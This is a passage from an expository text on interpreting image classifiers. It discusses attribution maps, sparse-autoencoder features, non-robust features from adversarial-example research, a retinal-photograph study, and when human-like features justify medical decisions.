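The three maps add up to the ordinary map, because relevance propagation divides each neuron's share in fixed proportions. The separate maps suggest that most of the score depends on redness, whereas the ordinary map would show only that the apple mattered.

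To check this, the researcher can recolour the apple green, keeping its shading and outline. If the score drops from 10 to 3, the classifier depended heavily on the colour. If it drops only to 9, either the name was wrong or other evidence made up for the loss. This tests the property directly without access to the network's internals, but the researcher has to think of the property first, and can look at the channels for candidates.

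Both steps can go wrong. If every image that strongly activates the first channel shows a red apple, the channel might respond to red, to smooth skin or to the combination. Naming the channel then involves the same ambiguity as reading the original map. A single channel can also respond to several unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reduced this problem with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as thousands of features with only a few active at a time. They then tested whether people could interpret the features.

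Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it responded, and an artificial image that activated it. They either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The median clicking score, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum, was 86 for a transformer trained on labels and 71 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Across the six models, participants agreed with each other least when describing DINOv2's features, yet they were also most confident. People may therefore choose a convincing but wrong name for a feature without noticing.

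A weakness of the test is that Colin and colleagues used RISE maps to decide where a feature responded, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same with another method. An older type of test, in which participants chose which of two new images activated a feature, had a worse fault because people could guess by elimination. With ResNet-50, they were right 60% of the time even when the examples carried almost no information about the feature.

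Edits have faults too. Painting an apple green also reduces its contrast with the leaves, and software that generates edits may change more than the researcher asked for. Tür and colleagues inspected 100 of their more complex edits by hand and found that 18 were unusable or not what they wanted. A control edit, such as changing the apple to a different red, would help separate the effect of the colour from that of the editing.

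### When people don't use a predictive feature

So far, a mismatch with people has looked like a fault. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it need not be. For a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they treat a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst small change δ to the image:

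useful: E[y × f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A faint pattern can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. To show that networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues made imperceptible changes to CIFAR-10 photographs until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. In the strictest version, they altered every dog photograph and relabelled it as a frog, and shifted the other classes in the same way, so that all the labels looked wrong to a person.

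A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It can't have learned this from the visible objects, since learning from the visible dogs would have led it to answer "frog". The faint patterns must therefore carry information about the classes. A map that highlighted them could be faithful and still make no sense to people.

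In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. It identified the patient's recorded sex with 86.5% accuracy on new photographs from the same source, although doctors knew of no feature that would let them do so. Nobody could draw a human importance map for this task, so feature alignment is undefined rather than low. The network's answers can still be checked, because a patient's sex doesn't depend on how anyone reads the photograph.

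Fel and colleagues contrast biomedical tasks of this kind, where predictions can be checked against a biological fact, with ImageNet, where the labels are noisy. If the class is "apple", what people mean by an apple is part of the task. A feature that leads the classifier to reject green apples is wrong by that definition, even if it predicts the test labels well.

### Changing conditions and decisions that need a reason

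The case for human features is strongest when conditions change. People recognise objects in poor light, from odd angles and in unfamiliar places, so the features they use must survive these changes. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is not evidence against this, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The faint patterns in their experiment might disappear with another camera, and by definition a small deliberate change can reverse them.

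Korot and colleagues did test other conditions, on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. The unknown feature carried over to new patients with healthy eyes, where accuracy was 85.4%, but was much less reliable in eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, where accuracy was 69.4%. The sample is small, but the results are evidence against both simple positions. A feature that people don't use can work outside the training data, but its limits are hard to predict when nobody knows what it is.

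A classifier that uses the same features as people isn't necessarily reliable either. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier research in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks performed on new data, and a warning that pushing medical classifiers towards shape may do harm. Doshi and colleagues report more encouraging results for overall shape, since networks with higher anagram scores also handled noise better. But those networks also differed in their training data and methods, so the use of shape may not be the cause. Testing a classifier under the new conditions, when possible, is better evidence than its resemblance to people, so human features are most useful as a guide to conditions that nobody has been able to test.

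A classifier's decision is also harder to justify when people can't check the feature it used. If a classifier reports an enlarged heart because the heart is wide compared with the chest, a radiologist can measure both and disagree. With the eye photographs, a doctor could check only how often the network had been right about other patients. That record may be enough for screening large numbers of people, as with a laboratory test whose mechanism is poorly understood. But it gives an individual patient little basis for contesting a result, and it doesn't tell the doctor whether that patient is an exception, unless someone has already found that the network fails on eyes like theirs.

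A recognisable feature helps only if the classifier used it. People don't always know which features they use, as the kimono experiment suggested, so a radiologist's stated reason may also be incomplete. But that reason is a claim about the patient, which a colleague can test on the same X-ray. An attribution map over the heart provides no such claim until someone has established that the classifier used the heart's width rather than its brightness or the image's texture.
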